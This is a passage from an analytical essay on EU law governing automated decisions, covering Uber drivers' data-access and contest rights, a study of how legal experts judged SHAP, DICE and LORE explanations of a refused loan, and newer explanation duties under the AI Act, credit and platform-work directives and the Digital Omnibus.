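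The GDPR allows a controller to ask for more information to confirm a person's identity only if it has reasonable doubts. BDK Advokati's *Key points from EDPB’s guidelines on the right of access* notes that the EDPB considers it generally inappropriate to demand a copy of an identity document, unless this is strictly necessary, suitable and in line with national law. Sending a confirmation message to the email address or phone number on the driver's Uber account would usually be less intrusive. Uber should not insist that the driver log in, since the block may prevent him from doing so. Identity checks can also delay the response, because the one-month deadline can stop running while the controller verifies who is asking, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

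The representative may not receive the reply. Arthur Cox reports that under the draft guidelines a controller could answer the person directly when the request came through a third party's online portal. This protects people against portals that collect data for their own purposes, but a driver may get a folder of files he cannot read and have to forward it to the union that asked for it. If he has expressly told Uber to reply to his lawyer, Uber seems to have little reason to send the reply elsewhere.

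PersonalData.IO avoids much of this by having workers make the requests themselves, so there is no mandate for Uber to verify and the association can concentrate on reading the files. Its guide for Uber Eats couriers, *How to retrieve your data* (2025), describes two steps. The courier first downloads a copy through the app, which takes about five minutes but yields less data, and then sends a fuller request under the GDPR, which takes about ten. The guide warns against sending both at once and asks couriers to contact the association when the first data arrive.

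Worker Info Exchange has also made requests to platforms on workers' behalf. After unsatisfactory replies, it worked with the ADCU to launch the lawsuits in Amsterdam. ITPro's *Uber drivers launch legal battle to see the company's algorithm* reports that several British drivers had received little or no data despite clear requests. Comparing many replies can also show what a company has left out. If 40 drivers receive their ratings and ten also receive internal tags about their performance, the other 30 know to ask for those tags.

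These organisations often want the data as evidence in other disputes, as the French drivers did. Companies have called this an abuse of the right of access. In *FT v DW* (2023), where a patient was considering a claim against his dentist, the CJEU held that people need not give reasons for wanting a copy of their data. The European Commission has since proposed limiting such requests.

### Whether a representative can contest the decision

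A driver may also want the lawyer or union to contest the deactivation directly with Uber. If the contract exception applied to the deactivation, Article 22(3) gives the driver a right to contest it, but neither that paragraph nor Article 80 specifies whether someone else may exercise that right on the driver's behalf.

Article 80 is better read as a guarantee for non-profit bodies than as a complete list of the rights a person can delegate. On this reading, it secures those bodies a role before authorities and courts, where national rules might otherwise exclude them, and leaves dealings with the controller to national law. Uber could argue that Article 80 omits the right to contest a decision, but it also omits the right of access, and the EDPB assumes in its guidelines that others can exercise that right for the person. Companies deal with customers' lawyers every day, and Article 12 obliges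 them to facilitate the rights in Article 22. A company that ignored a challenge because it came from a lawyer would hinder those rights.

The right to express a point of view is more personal. A lawyer can write that the driver spent the week at an airport, but only the driver can answer a question about a particular trip. Uber should therefore be free to ask him such questions, with his lawyer present if he wishes. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave weight to whether Uber had heard the drivers, so exchanging letters with a lawyer might not be enough to show that an employee had considered the case properly.

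An association without a mandate can tell an authority that Uber has no proper procedure for contesting deactivations, because this affects every driver. But it cannot contest one driver's deactivation, because he may prefer to settle or leave the platform quietly, and may have good reason to keep an accusation of fraud out of a public campaign.

### An explanation for the driver or for the lawyer

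Under Article 12 and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the explanation has to be intelligible to the driver himself. A company therefore cannot meet its duty just by sending his representative a technical document that most drivers would not understand, even if the representative is a lawyer or a union's data specialist who can use it.

The AP's 2023 decision shows how strictly a regulator can apply this. Uber had answered access requests with CSV files, which store a table as lines of text with commas between the values. A spreadsheet program may not open such a file properly in France or the Netherlands, where the comma is the decimal sign. The driver then sees long rows of unbroken text. The AP objected to the lack of instructions for opening the files, not to the CSV format itself. Uber thought an average person could search the internet for help.

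The 26 pages of accompanying notes explained the values in the files, including telematics and device data, but were available only in English until June 2022. Uber replied that French drivers must pass an examination that includes English at level A2, the second lowest on the European scale. The AP answered that someone at that level can read short, simple texts such as menus and timetables. It added that a candidate could pass the examination with four correct answers out of 20 in English, if their other marks were good enough.

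PersonalData.IO could presumably have opened the files and read the notes for the drivers. The AP still asked what the drivers themselves could do with them, which seems right. Otherwise a company could make its answers so difficult that people without a representative would get nothing useful from them. A driver also has to understand the reasons for a decision before he can instruct a lawyer, because the lawyer does not know which of the recorded trips took place.

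The company can send a plain explanation for the driver and technical details for his lawyer. But the lawyer cannot demand the details merely because she would understand them. Her mandate lets her exercise the driver's right, and hiring an expert does not expand that right. If the plain explanation is too vague to check, she can ask for more on that ground, as the driver could have done himself.

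### What drivers gain and risk by acting together

Many people never use these rights because they have not heard of them. According to PPC Land, AP research published in April 2026 found that nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision. An association can tell its members about these rights, draft one good request for all of them and pay for a lawyer no single driver could afford. Janssen and Singh (2022) list collective bargaining power and pooled data among the benefits that supporters expect from data intermediaries.

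Pooling drivers' replies can reveal patterns that an individual explanation cannot. Suppose a union collects the replies of 150 drivers, 50 of whom work mainly at airports. Uber's software has flagged 20 of the airport drivers (40 per cent) and 10 of the other 100 (10 per cent). The difference suggests that the fraud rule wrongly flags ordinary airport work as cheating. A driver who knew only his own cancellations could hardly have shown this. The same method could support a claim of discrimination.

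The union should be careful with such figures, because drivers who have had trouble with Uber are more likely to send in their data. If blocked airport drivers are especially keen to do so, the difference may come from who sent in data. An authority could check this by requiring Uber to provide the figures for all its drivers.

Pooling members' data also strengthens the case for secrecy. The Amsterdam judge let Uber withhold the ratio of cancelled to completed rides at which it begins to suspect a driver of fraud. If a union learns that the software flagged one member with 15 cancellations and 60 completed rides, but not another with 13 and 60, it can guess that the limit lies between 22 and 25 per cent. If it published that estimate, dishonest drivers could stay below the limit. This is a fair reason to keep some details from a union, though a court or authority should decide which details.

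Drivers also take a risk when they rely on representatives. Giannopoulou and colleagues point out that people are vulnerable to intermediaries as well as controllers, and call for institutional safeguards and accountability. A union that stores thousands of location histories becomes a controller itself and has to keep them secure. Its interests may also differ from a member's. The union may want a judgment that exposes Uber's algorithm, while the driver would accept a quick settlement and the return of his account.

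The French complaint was also slow. More than six years passed between the LDH's letter to the CNIL and the fine for automatic deactivations, and by then Uber had stopped the practice. The appeals will add to the delay. A driver who cannot work needs an answer within days or weeks, so he would still have to contest the deactivation with Uber while an association pursues the wider complaint.

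## A refused loan explained to nine legal experts

A bank that has to explain an automated refusal will probably use software to do so. Computer scientists have developed many methods for this, called explainable AI, and often promote them as a way to help people contest decisions. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, showed the output of some popular methods to legal experts and asked whether it would help.

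The researchers contacted about thirty experts on the GDPR and automated decisions. Nine returned valid questionnaires, and the researchers also held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each. In the questionnaire, each expert played a bank's in-house legal adviser reviewing the explanations the bank would give customers after refusing them a loan.

The refusals came from a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees. State and colleagues trained it on data about 1,000 German loans from 1973 to 1975, with 20 facts about each. They modernised the data slightly by changing Deutschmarks to euros and telephone ownership to electric car ownership. The model gives each applicant a risk score, and the bank lends only if the score is below 0.5. The model classified 81.5 per cent of loans correctly. A bank that approved everyone would have been right about 70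 per cent of the loans, the share that were good.

### Four explanations of one refusal

One applicant was 32, unemployed and living in rented housing, with less than €100 in savings and no current account. The applicant wanted to borrow €1,282 over 24 months for furniture or equipment. The model returned a risk score of 0.68, so the bank refused. The experts saw explanations of this refusal from several methods. The applicant's details differed slightly in each explanation so that the experts could not rely on what they had learned from the previous one.

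SHAP divides a model's result among the facts the model used. It uses Shapley values, which game theorists developed to share a joint gain among players according to what each contributes. This applicant's risk score was 0.38 above the average of 0.30, and SHAP divided that difference among the facts about the applicant.

Suppose only two facts mattered. With only the missing current account, the score would be 0.50. With only the low savings, it would be 0.40, and with both it is 0.68. The missing account therefore adds 0.20 if SHAP considers it first and 0.28 if it considers it second. The low savings add 0.10 or 0.18. SHAP takes the average for each:

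Missing account: (0.20 + 0.28) / 2 = 0.24

Low savings: (0.10 + 0.18) / 2 = 0.14

Together these make up the 0.38. With 20 facts there are far more possible orders, but the principle is the same. Local SHAP shows the shares for one applicant as bars, red for facts that raise the score and blue for facts that lower it. Global SHAP averages the shares over many applicants to show which facts generally affect the score most.

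DICE produces several counterfactuals for the same person. Here it found two changed versions of the applicant that the model would have accepted. Both had an overdrawn current account, but one also had a guarantor and the other had at least three dependants. Both counterfactuals are true of the model, but the second is a strange thing to tell a customer, who might well ask why the bank prefers borrowers with an overdraft and more people to support.

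LORE gives one rule for the model's decision and another for the opposite decision. Its rule for the refusal combined conditions on the current account, savings, assets, instalments and size of the loan. Its other rule was that the model would accept the applicant if the value for "checking_account" were above 0.50 and nothing else changed. That number is a rescaled category, not an amount of money. It seems to stand for an account that is not overdrawn, but a customer would be unlikely to guess this.

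### How the experts judged them

Each expert assessed global SHAP and two of the other three explanations for two refused applicants, one who was actually a bad risk and one who was a good risk. The experts' answers differed little between the two cases. That seems right, because nobody knows at the time of a refusal whether the customer would have repaid, so a duty to explain can't depend on it.

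| Explanation | Experts who judged it | Does it give enough of the reasons? | Does it help the customer contest the refusal? | Does it help her check that the refusal was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | No | No | No |
| Local SHAP | 8 | No, by a small majority | Evenly divided | No |
| DICE | 6 | No agreement | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | 4 | No | Half no, half unsure | Divided |

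Global SHAP did worst because it contained nothing about the individual customer. One expert could not use it to construct a coherent argument that the customer was creditworthy. Another said local SHAP at least showed customers where to inquire further, but several experts found the plots confusing and would have preferred plain text. Opinions on LORE ranged from one expert who called it "hardly helpful" to another who found it clearer than the other explanations they had seen.

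The experts disagreed about DICE too. One pointed out that customers could use it to check that the bank had entered their data correctly. For instance, if the applicant did have a current account, either counterfactual would reveal the bank's mistake. Another expert thought DICE would please customers who wanted to improve their finances and apply again, but did not see how it could help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. Both experts seem to be right, since challenging incorrect data requires different information from challenging discrimination.

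One or two different answers could have removed the small majority in favour of DICE. Six experts each answered the question for two refusals, so there were at most 12 answers.

The experts found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete, and the interviews confirmed this. Interviewees wanted simple language combined with pictures, and one suggested offering more detail to customers who click for it. Two wanted the bank to justify its decision as well as describe how the model had reached it. SHAP can show that the missing current account raised the applicant's score, but not why a bank should distrust people without one. One interviewee remarked that such explanations mostly lack the arguments a person would want to make. Another cared more about customers having an efficient complaints procedure than about whether they could understand the rules.

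One interviewee distinguished "two different benchmarks", the average person and the average lawyer, while another doubted that an average user exists. The CJEU has since ruled that the data subject must be able to understand the explanation. In *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) likewise thought that the GDPR calls for explanations an average person can follow, but that a company defending itself against a claim for damages would have to publish far more detail. A customer who contests a refusal may need both levels, the simpler one to notice that something is wrong and the more detailed one for her lawyer to prove it. The explanations in the study did badly even with lawyers who specialise in the subject, so most bank customers would probably find them harder to understand.

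### How far the study can be trusted

State and colleagues do not claim that their results hold for legal experts in general. They recruited the experts, most of them academics, through their own professional networks, and they acknowledge asking leading questions. They also started from the premise that people need an explanation to contest a decision, so it is unsurprising that they found a close connection between an explanation's perceived compliance with the GDPR and its usefulness for exercising rights.

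The bank was hypothetical, and the researchers told the experts to assume its explanations were truthful. They designed the study before the CJEU defined what a controller must explain, so the experts could not apply that standard.

The experts judged nearly raw software output with short accompanying texts. A bank could turn the same output into a letter: "Our records show that you have no current account. We would have lent you the money if you had had an account, even an overdrawn one, and a guarantor." Customers would presumably understand this better than a table of 20 coded attributes, but they still would not know whether the bank could lawfully treat people without an account this way.

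### Whether explanations are the right remedy

Edwards and Veale argued in 2018 that a right to explanation would put too much of the work on the people affected. Access requests already took a lot of time and persistence, and mainly journalists and insiders used them effectively. Few ordinary customers would demand an explanation and then use it to challenge a bank.

They also doubted that explanations would reveal the most serious faults. Bias in a system is usually unintended and may become visible only when someone compares many users. Even if one customer discovers it, it is often too late to help her. Edwards and Veale feared a "transparency fallacy", in which a right that people can't use creates the impression that the law has solved the problem. They thought this had already happened with online consent, because people agree to privacy policies they have not read.

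They wanted to keep individual rights but give more attention to other tools, such as assessing a system's impact before anyone uses it, building data protection into its design, and having agencies act for users. Their complaint that the EU lacked class actions is out of date, because the EU has since required member states to allow collective claims for consumers. Individual requests have also exposed faults, as CK's did, though her years in court support their point about the burden.

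### When the bank chooses the explanation

The experts in the study could trust the bank. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, by Bordt, Finck and colleagues, covers cases where the parties' interests conflict. A bank that expects a challenge has an incentive to give the customer as little useful information as possible. It can do this without lying, because there are usually many true explanations of a complex model's result.

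Bordt and colleagues tested this on an earlier version of the German loan data. With a common type of model, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. A bank that received the two DICE results above could send the applicant the sensible one about the guarantor and leave out the odd one about the dependants, without saying anything false.

Methods that assign a weight to each factor leave similar room for choice. Bordt and colleagues used four of them to explain one model's prediction about one person and got four clearly different sets of weights. For example, SHAP gave a large weight to the first of 12 factors, while a method based on DICE gave the largest weight to the ninth.

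The result also depends on which group the software compares the customer with. If a bank compares a woman only with other women, SHAP gives her sex no weight, because everyone in the group shares it, but if the bank compares her with all applicants, SHAP may give her sex a large weight. Both calculations are correct, and Bordt and colleagues see no obvious rule for choosing between them.

An explanation can look reasonable even when the model has learned nothing. On a medical dataset, Bordt and colleagues found it hard to distinguish the SHAP explanations of a model with 96 per cent accuracy from those of the same kind of model trained on random labels.

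They conclude that complex models have no single true reason for a result, and that explanations produced afterwards are "either trivial or harmful" when the parties' interests conflict. An examiner who is allowed to put test cases to a bank's system should ignore the bank's explanations and test its decisions directly. They argue that a legislator who does not want to leave the bank this much discretion should require simpler models that people can understand without such explanations. Chung and colleagues make the related point that a complete explanation of a model could replace it.

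The advice to test the system is sound, but "trivial or harmful" goes too far. If the applicant's file wrongly shows no current account, a counterfactual that mentions the account is useful, no matter how many others exist. But the applicant depends on the bank to choose that one. The CJEU has narrowed the choice somewhat by requiring all relevant information about the procedure "actually applied", though it did not say how to select from 100 true counterfactuals.

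### Evidence other than explanations

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that even an explanation the customer can trust will usually not show that the decision was wrong. They leave aside objections to the bank's policy and judge the decision by the bank's own standard. They count a refusal as wrong if the customer's true probability of repaying, given correct data, is high enough for the bank to lend.

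Their main example is a decision tree they trained on the German loan data. It refused someone a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. Asking for more money should hardly make an applicant safer, so the counterfactual reveals a mistake in the model, but not where the mistake is. It may be the refusal at 1,344 or the acceptance at 1,382. If only the acceptance is wrong, the customer has found a real fault but still has no claim to the loan.

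Freiesleben and colleagues show that the same limit applies to two other popular methods, LIME and Anchors. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one person, and Anchors looks for conditions that almost guarantee the result. Both can expose an error somewhere near the customer's case, but most models have such errors.

The tree in the example was an unusually bad model. Freiesleben and colleagues let it grow without limits, and it classified only 68 per cent of loans correctly, slightly worse than approving everyone. A bank's model would probably behave less erratically, but the logical point does not depend on how erratic the model is.

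They propose three kinds of evidence that could justify changing a decision. One is an error in the bank's records. If the correct value would have led to a loan, the refusal was wrong by the bank's own standard. To find this out, customers need to see their data and test the corrected value in the model.

Another is information the model never used, such as our customer's hospital stay. Somebody at the bank has to decide how much such evidence changes her chance of repaying.

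The remaining kind is disagreement between equally good models. Training a model involves some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers with which it starts, and different choices can lead to different results for the same person. Suppose a bank trains 100 equally good models, of which 60 would refuse a customer and 40 would accept her. If she should have received the loan, 60 of the models are wrong. If she should not have, 40 are wrong. Whichever is true, the bank's method of building models fails in her case at least 40 per cent of the time:

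P(wrong) ≥ min(0.60, 0.40) = 0.40

This shows that the result depended partly on chance, which seems a good reason to let a person decide. The refusal may still have been correct, since most of the models gave the same result.

Freiesleben and colleagues think that people may already have a right to all three under the GDPR. Their argument is convincing for wrong data, which customers can obtain and have corrected, and for new information, which they can present under the right to express a point of view. It is less convincing for the comparison of models, where it rests on the idea that an explanation should cover uncertainty and on a non-binding passage in Recital 71 about minimising errors. But the explanation the CJEU described concerns the procedure the bank actually applied, and the other 99 models played no part in the refusal.

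They admit that all this could be expensive for banks and might expose trade secrets. They respond that if a company can't give people what they need to contest a decision, it may be questionable whether the company should automate that decision.

### Letting customers choose the question

Huang and Grote (2026) partly defend counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. In their view, a person can contest a decision with enough evidence to start a review, which is less than she would need to overturn it. This fits Article 22(3), which lets a customer contest a refusal without first proving that it was wrong. The person who could have borrowed 1,382 but not 1,344 has given an employee a strong reason to look at her file, even though she has not shown that the bank owes her a loan.

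On this standard, one well-chosen counterfactual may be enough. If a company's software would have offered a rejected applicant an interview had he been white, he has grounds to demand a review. Other cases require further evidence. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American who had bipolar disorder and was rejected for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. A counterfactual could show that better test results would have got him an interview, but he would also have to show that his illness had lowered the results and was not relevant to the work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support this, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might not.

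Companies may not provide the counterfactuals that someone contesting a decision most needs. Most research on counterfactuals aims to help people succeed next time, so it favours facts they can change, such as whether they have a guarantor. Someone who suspects discrimination needs counterfactuals about facts that people cannot easily change, such as race, sex or age. Software designed to give useful advice will therefore tend to leave these out.

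Checking for discrimination can also take many counterfactuals. A model might reject a black woman even if she were white, and even if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. With *n* characteristics and one alternative for each, there are 2^*n* − 1 combinations to test, so two characteristics give three combinations and five give 31.

Huang and Grote therefore propose that people should be able to test their own counterfactuals a limited number of times. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend much the same thing, which they call "what-if" access, although they present it as an alternative to ordinary explanations. The two proposals are similar because a what-if query is a counterfactual in which the customer chooses what to change. What-if access also addresses much of Bordt and colleagues' objection, since the bank no longer selects which true statement the customer sees.

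Queries also have limits. The German loan data record sex and marital status in a single field, and one of its categories contains both single men and women who are not single. The applicant in State and colleagues' study was in that category, so no query could have changed only the applicant's sex. Queries about one person also cannot reveal indirect discrimination. Unlimited queries would help competitors and fraudsters reconstruct a model, a risk that also came up in State and colleagues' interviews. Allowing each customer a small number of queries seems a reasonable compromise, especially if an authority can make unlimited queries.

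### Experiments with people who are not lawyers

What ordinary customers do with an explanation matters a great deal, but researchers often do not find out. State and colleagues cite two surveys in which only about a fifth of explanation methods had been tested with people. Recent experiments with loans have begun to fill this gap, but three of them did not ask participants to contest a refusal.

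In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants acted as the lender. After eight practice cases, they decided on eight loan requests, either alone or with the help of an AI system. Some saw SHAP-style weights and others saw three counterfactuals from DICE. The AI was sometimes wrong, so the study bears on whether explanations help people notice a bad recommendation. A bank employee reviewing a customer's challenge has this task, which differs from the customer's own.

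*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) put participants closer to the customer's position. They saw refused loan applications and chose between two counterfactuals for each. Those who returned for a second session received 34 refusals based on their earlier answers. The researchers found that participants had personal limits on how much they would change a fact, such as the size of the loan. Knowing these limits helps a bank give advice that people will follow, but such advice assumes that they accept the refusal.

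*Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) tested statements about changes that would have made no difference. In one scenario, a bank refuses a loan of $14,318 to a 57-year-old woman named Cora. The shorter feedback is that the bank would have refused even $1,397. The longer version adds that her age is the reason. Participants chose the more useful of the two. If Cora wants to contest the refusal, the longer version is better because it gives her a reason to ask the bank to justify its use of age.

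However, people may prefer an explanation that doesn't help them contest a decision. One of State and colleagues' experts thought DICE would make customers happy without helping them detect discrimination. A more direct test than asking for preferences would be to put mistakes into some applicants' files, give everyone an explanation of their refusal, and count how many found the mistake and persuaded a reviewer to correct it.

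## Explanation duties in newer laws and the proposal to amend Article 22

Under the GDPR, a refused applicant has to get an explanation through the right of access. Newer laws on public administration, AI, consumer credit and platform work impose an express duty to explain. But in November 2025, the European Commission proposed to give companies more freedom to automate decisions and more grounds for refusing access requests.

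### French rules on administrative algorithms

Since September 2017, French public bodies have had to say when they use an algorithm to reach a decision about someone. If the person asks, the authority must disclose how much and in what way the algorithm contributed, which data it used and where they came from, what operations it performed, and how it weighted its parameters in that person's case. These duties also apply when an official makes the decision with an algorithm's help.

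Law 2018-493 of June 2018, which adapted French law to the GDPR, allowed public bodies to leave individual decisions entirely to software, relying on the exception in Article 22(2)(b) for decisions authorised by law. The software may not use sensitive data. Public bodies must understand the program and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the authority applied the program to them. The person can appeal within the administration, and software alone may not decide the appeal. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision that does not mention the algorithm has been void.

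A group of senators challenged the law before it took effect. France's Constitutional Council upheld these rules in decision 2018-765 DC, but concluded from them that an authority may not base a decision on an algorithm alone if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a legally protected secret, or if the algorithm can revise its own rules without the controller's supervision and approval.

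Under the first conclusion, a French authority that insists on secrecy has to put an official in charge of the decision. Secrecy usually limits only the explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a trade secret could reduce what the credit agency had to tell CK, but the agency could go on scoring people. The second conclusion does not exclude a model that the authority trained once, checked and then left unchanged, because such a model does not revise its own rules. The authority would still have to explain the model's results in detail.

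The 2018 law requires less of private companies. A bank that relies on contract or consent must disclose, on request, the rules that define the processing and the main features of how it applied them, except for legally protected secrets. French bank customers therefore had an express right to something close to an explanation almost seven years before the CJEU interpreted the GDPR as granting a right to an explanation.

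### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, contains an article headed "Right to explanation of individual decision-making". It applies when a company or authority bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act, other than systems for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, select job applicants or allocate tasks to workers based on their behaviour. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

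Anyone affected in this way can ask the deployer (the organisation using the system) for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes with the system's help. If a loan officer carefully reviews an AI system's recommendation and then refuses a loan, the customer has no right to contest the refusal under Article 22(3) but can ask for an explanation under Article 86.

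However, the AI Act gives that customer no right to a review. According to a recital, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, but those rights have to come from other laws, such as equality law. Under the Act itself, the customer can only complain to the authority that supervises AI systems.

Our customer with 30 points might not benefit. The Act does not treat a program as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote, and the bank's employees may have set every point on the scorecard. A random forest like the one in the study with nine legal experts would count as AI. A bank that buys its scores could also argue that the credit agency is the deployer. The agency could reply, much as SCHUFA did, that it did not refuse the loan.

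It is also unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 changed the timetable days before that date. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* that the regulation postponed the obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not one of those obligations, since it is in a later chapter on supervision and remedies. The Commission originally proposed delaying only the first three sections of Chapter III.

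But those three sections include Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* summarises the compromise text, which likewise tied the new date to systems classified as high-risk under that article. A bank could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027. That argument is hard to answer, and a customer would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone before then.

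Article 26(11), which requires that people be told when a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them, is in one of the postponed sections. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* lists this duty among the provisions that received a fixed date. So even if Article 86 already applies, many people will not know that they have anything to ask about.

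### Refused loans and blocked accounts

The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225) covers our customer's case. Under Article 18, a consumer can demand human intervention from the lender whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The directive defines this intervention as the right to express a point of view, to ask for a review of the assessment and the loan decision, and to get a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision.

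This applies whether the lender uses a simple scorecard or AI, and whether a loan officer or a program makes the decision. The lender must also tell a rejected applicant that it used automated processing, that she has a right to a human assessment, and how she can contest the decision. She still has to ask for the explanation, but the lender's notice informs her that she can. If the refusal was based on a credit database, Article 19 requires the lender to identify the database and the categories of data it took into account, which would help her find a payment recorded in error.

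The directive does not cover mortgages or most loans above €100,000, and lenders review their own decisions. Member states have had to apply their national versions only since 20 November 2026, so there is little experience with them yet.

The Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831) goes further for people who work through apps. Under Article 11, they can demand an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported. The platform must give them a contact person with the authority to discuss the facts and reasons. If such a decision restricts, suspends or closes an account, refuses payment or has a similar effect, the platform must provide written reasons without being asked, by the day the decision takes effect.

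The worker, or a representative where national law allows it, can then request a review. The platform has two weeks to give a precise written reply. If its decision infringed the worker's rights, it must correct the decision or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. Under Article 10, only a human may decide to suspend or close an account.

The Amsterdam drivers waited years for less than they would have received under the newer rules. Under those rules, the driver whom Uber accused of collecting too many cancellation fees would have received reasons on the day Uber blocked him, and he could have told the contact person that he had spent the week at an airport.

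Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive does not apply to people who are also "business users" under the EU's 2019 regulation on online platforms and the businesses that sell through them. A platform might argue that self-employed drivers are business users and so fall outside Article 11. The 2019 regulation has its own rules on giving reasons and handling complaints, but the Commission has proposed to repeal most of it. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to implement the directive.

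| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can learn | Review | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French rules of 2017 and 2018 | Public bodies' decisions about individuals using an algorithm | Data, parameters and weights in the person's own case | Appeal, which software alone may not decide | September 2017; full automation since June 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on most Annex III systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None | August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 in practice |
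| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Credit decisions involving automated processing | The assessment, its logic and risks, and its effect on the decision | By the lender | 20 November 2026 |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Decisions that an automated system took or supported | An explanation; written reasons for serious decisions | Written reply within two weeks | 2 December 2026 |

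### What the newer laws imply about the GDPR

A bank could argue that these laws prove the GDPR contained no duty to explain, because the EU states such a duty expressly when it wants one. Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025) draw a similar contrast in *The Right to Explanation*, calling Article 86 a "full-fledged" right to explanation and describing Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR as mainly rights to information. But they deliberately leave the dispute about the GDPR aside, so they assume this contrast rather than argue for it.

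All three EU laws also cover decisions in which a person plays a real part, so legislators had good reason to write them whatever the GDPR required. This weakens the inference that the GDPR lacked a duty to explain. Article 86(3) of the AI Act limits the right to an explanation to cases where EU law does not already provide it, so its drafters allowed that another law might. Eight months after the EU adopted the AI Act, the CJEU found a "genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15 of the GDPR.

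The opposite inference is that the new laws only state explicitly what Article 22(3) had always implied. The best support for this is the Consumer Credit Directive, which makes an explanation part of "human intervention", one of the three safeguards listed in Article 22(3). Legislators may have understood the term this way in 2023. But the directive defines it for lenders, including those whose decisions fall outside Article 22, and that definition does not settle what the term means in a different law adopted seven years earlier.

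France had to provide "suitable measures" for decisions authorised by law, and it chose a detailed explanation as one of them. This confirms that an explanation can be a suitable measure, which Wachter and colleagues accepted as a possible reading in 2017, but it does not show that every controller has to provide one.

The newer laws are more useful evidence on whether a company must give reasons without being asked. The Platform Work Directive requires companies to do so for serious decisions, and the Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to tell rejected applicants what they can ask for. Article 22(3) contains neither duty. Its silence makes it harder to argue that a bank must include the decisive reasons in every automated refusal, as the Berlin authority's reasoning suggests. The words "suitable measures" still leave room for that argument, but EU legislators have since written a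 duty to give reasons expressly into another law.

### The Commission's new wording of Article 22

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. In EU jargon, an omnibus is one legal instrument that amends many others. The package contained two proposals. The one on AI became Regulation 2026/1744. The other, which the EU has not yet adopted, would amend the GDPR and several laws on data, cookies and cybersecurity. According to Rijo, the Commission expected the package to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

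The Commission would merge the right in Article 22(1) and the exceptions in Article 22(2) into one paragraph, under which a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only if one of the three existing grounds applies. It would leave the three safeguards, including the right to contest, unchanged and would not add an explanation to them.

The stated reason for amending Article 22 is legal certainty. Under the proposed recital, the law should make clear that automated decisions "are allowed when specific conditions are met". EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objects that this turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions.

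Read literally, the two versions forbid the same decisions, since a rule that allows automated decisions only in three cases prohibits them in all others. The Commission's wording would even remove the word "right", which Thouvenin and colleagues used to argue that Article 22(1) applies only when people invoke it. EDRi's concern is more convincing as a prediction about the courts. Judges usually read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, but they may feel less need to read the conditions of a permission that way.

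The change to the contract exception would have a greater effect. The Commission would let a company rely on the exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". That is nearly the opposite of the Article 29 Working Party's test, under which the exception does not apply if effective, less intrusive means exist.

The dispute is over whether the decision itself or its automation must be necessary for the contract. A bank cannot lend without deciding whether to lend, but it often does not need to automate that decision, because an employee could read the file instead. Article 22(2)(a) currently requires "the decision" to be necessary, which gives the Commission some support. But if any decision that precedes a contract is enough, the word "necessary" excludes very little, and the exception covers nearly every automated refusal of a loan,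 a tenancy or a phone contract.

The Working Party's test also has a weakness, because it can treat two lenders differently for making the same decision with the same program. A bank with 200 loan officers would find it hard to show that it needs automation, while an online lender with five could point to the thousands of applications it receives. Yet a customer may be no worse off with the bank, which at least has people who could review her case. The Commission's text removes this inconsistency, but by letting both lenders automate.

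### One refused loan under three versions

Suppose the bank's program refuses our customer with 30 points, and the bank has employees who could have assessed her application. She did not consent to automation, and no law authorises it. The table also includes the drafts that the Council's rotating presidency circulated in April and May 2026.

| | GDPR today | Commission's proposal | Council presidency's drafts |
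|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the rule | A right not to be subject to the decision, with exceptions | Automated decisions allowed only on three grounds | A right not to be subject to the decision, with exceptions |
| Can the bank rely on the contract? | Doubtful, because its staff could decide | Yes, under the article itself | Probably, with the help of a recital |
| Can she contest the refusal? | Yes, if the contract exception applies | Yes | Yes, if the contract exception applies |
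| When is her access request abusive? | When the bank proves an abusive intention | Also when she uses it for purposes other than protecting her data | When the bank proves an abusive intention |

Today she can argue that the automated refusal was unlawful from the start. The Commission's proposal would largely remove this argument by making it easier for companies to automate decisions lawfully. She would be left with the right to contest the refusal, and people in her position would depend more on an explanation, because contesting a refusal usually requires knowing what caused it.

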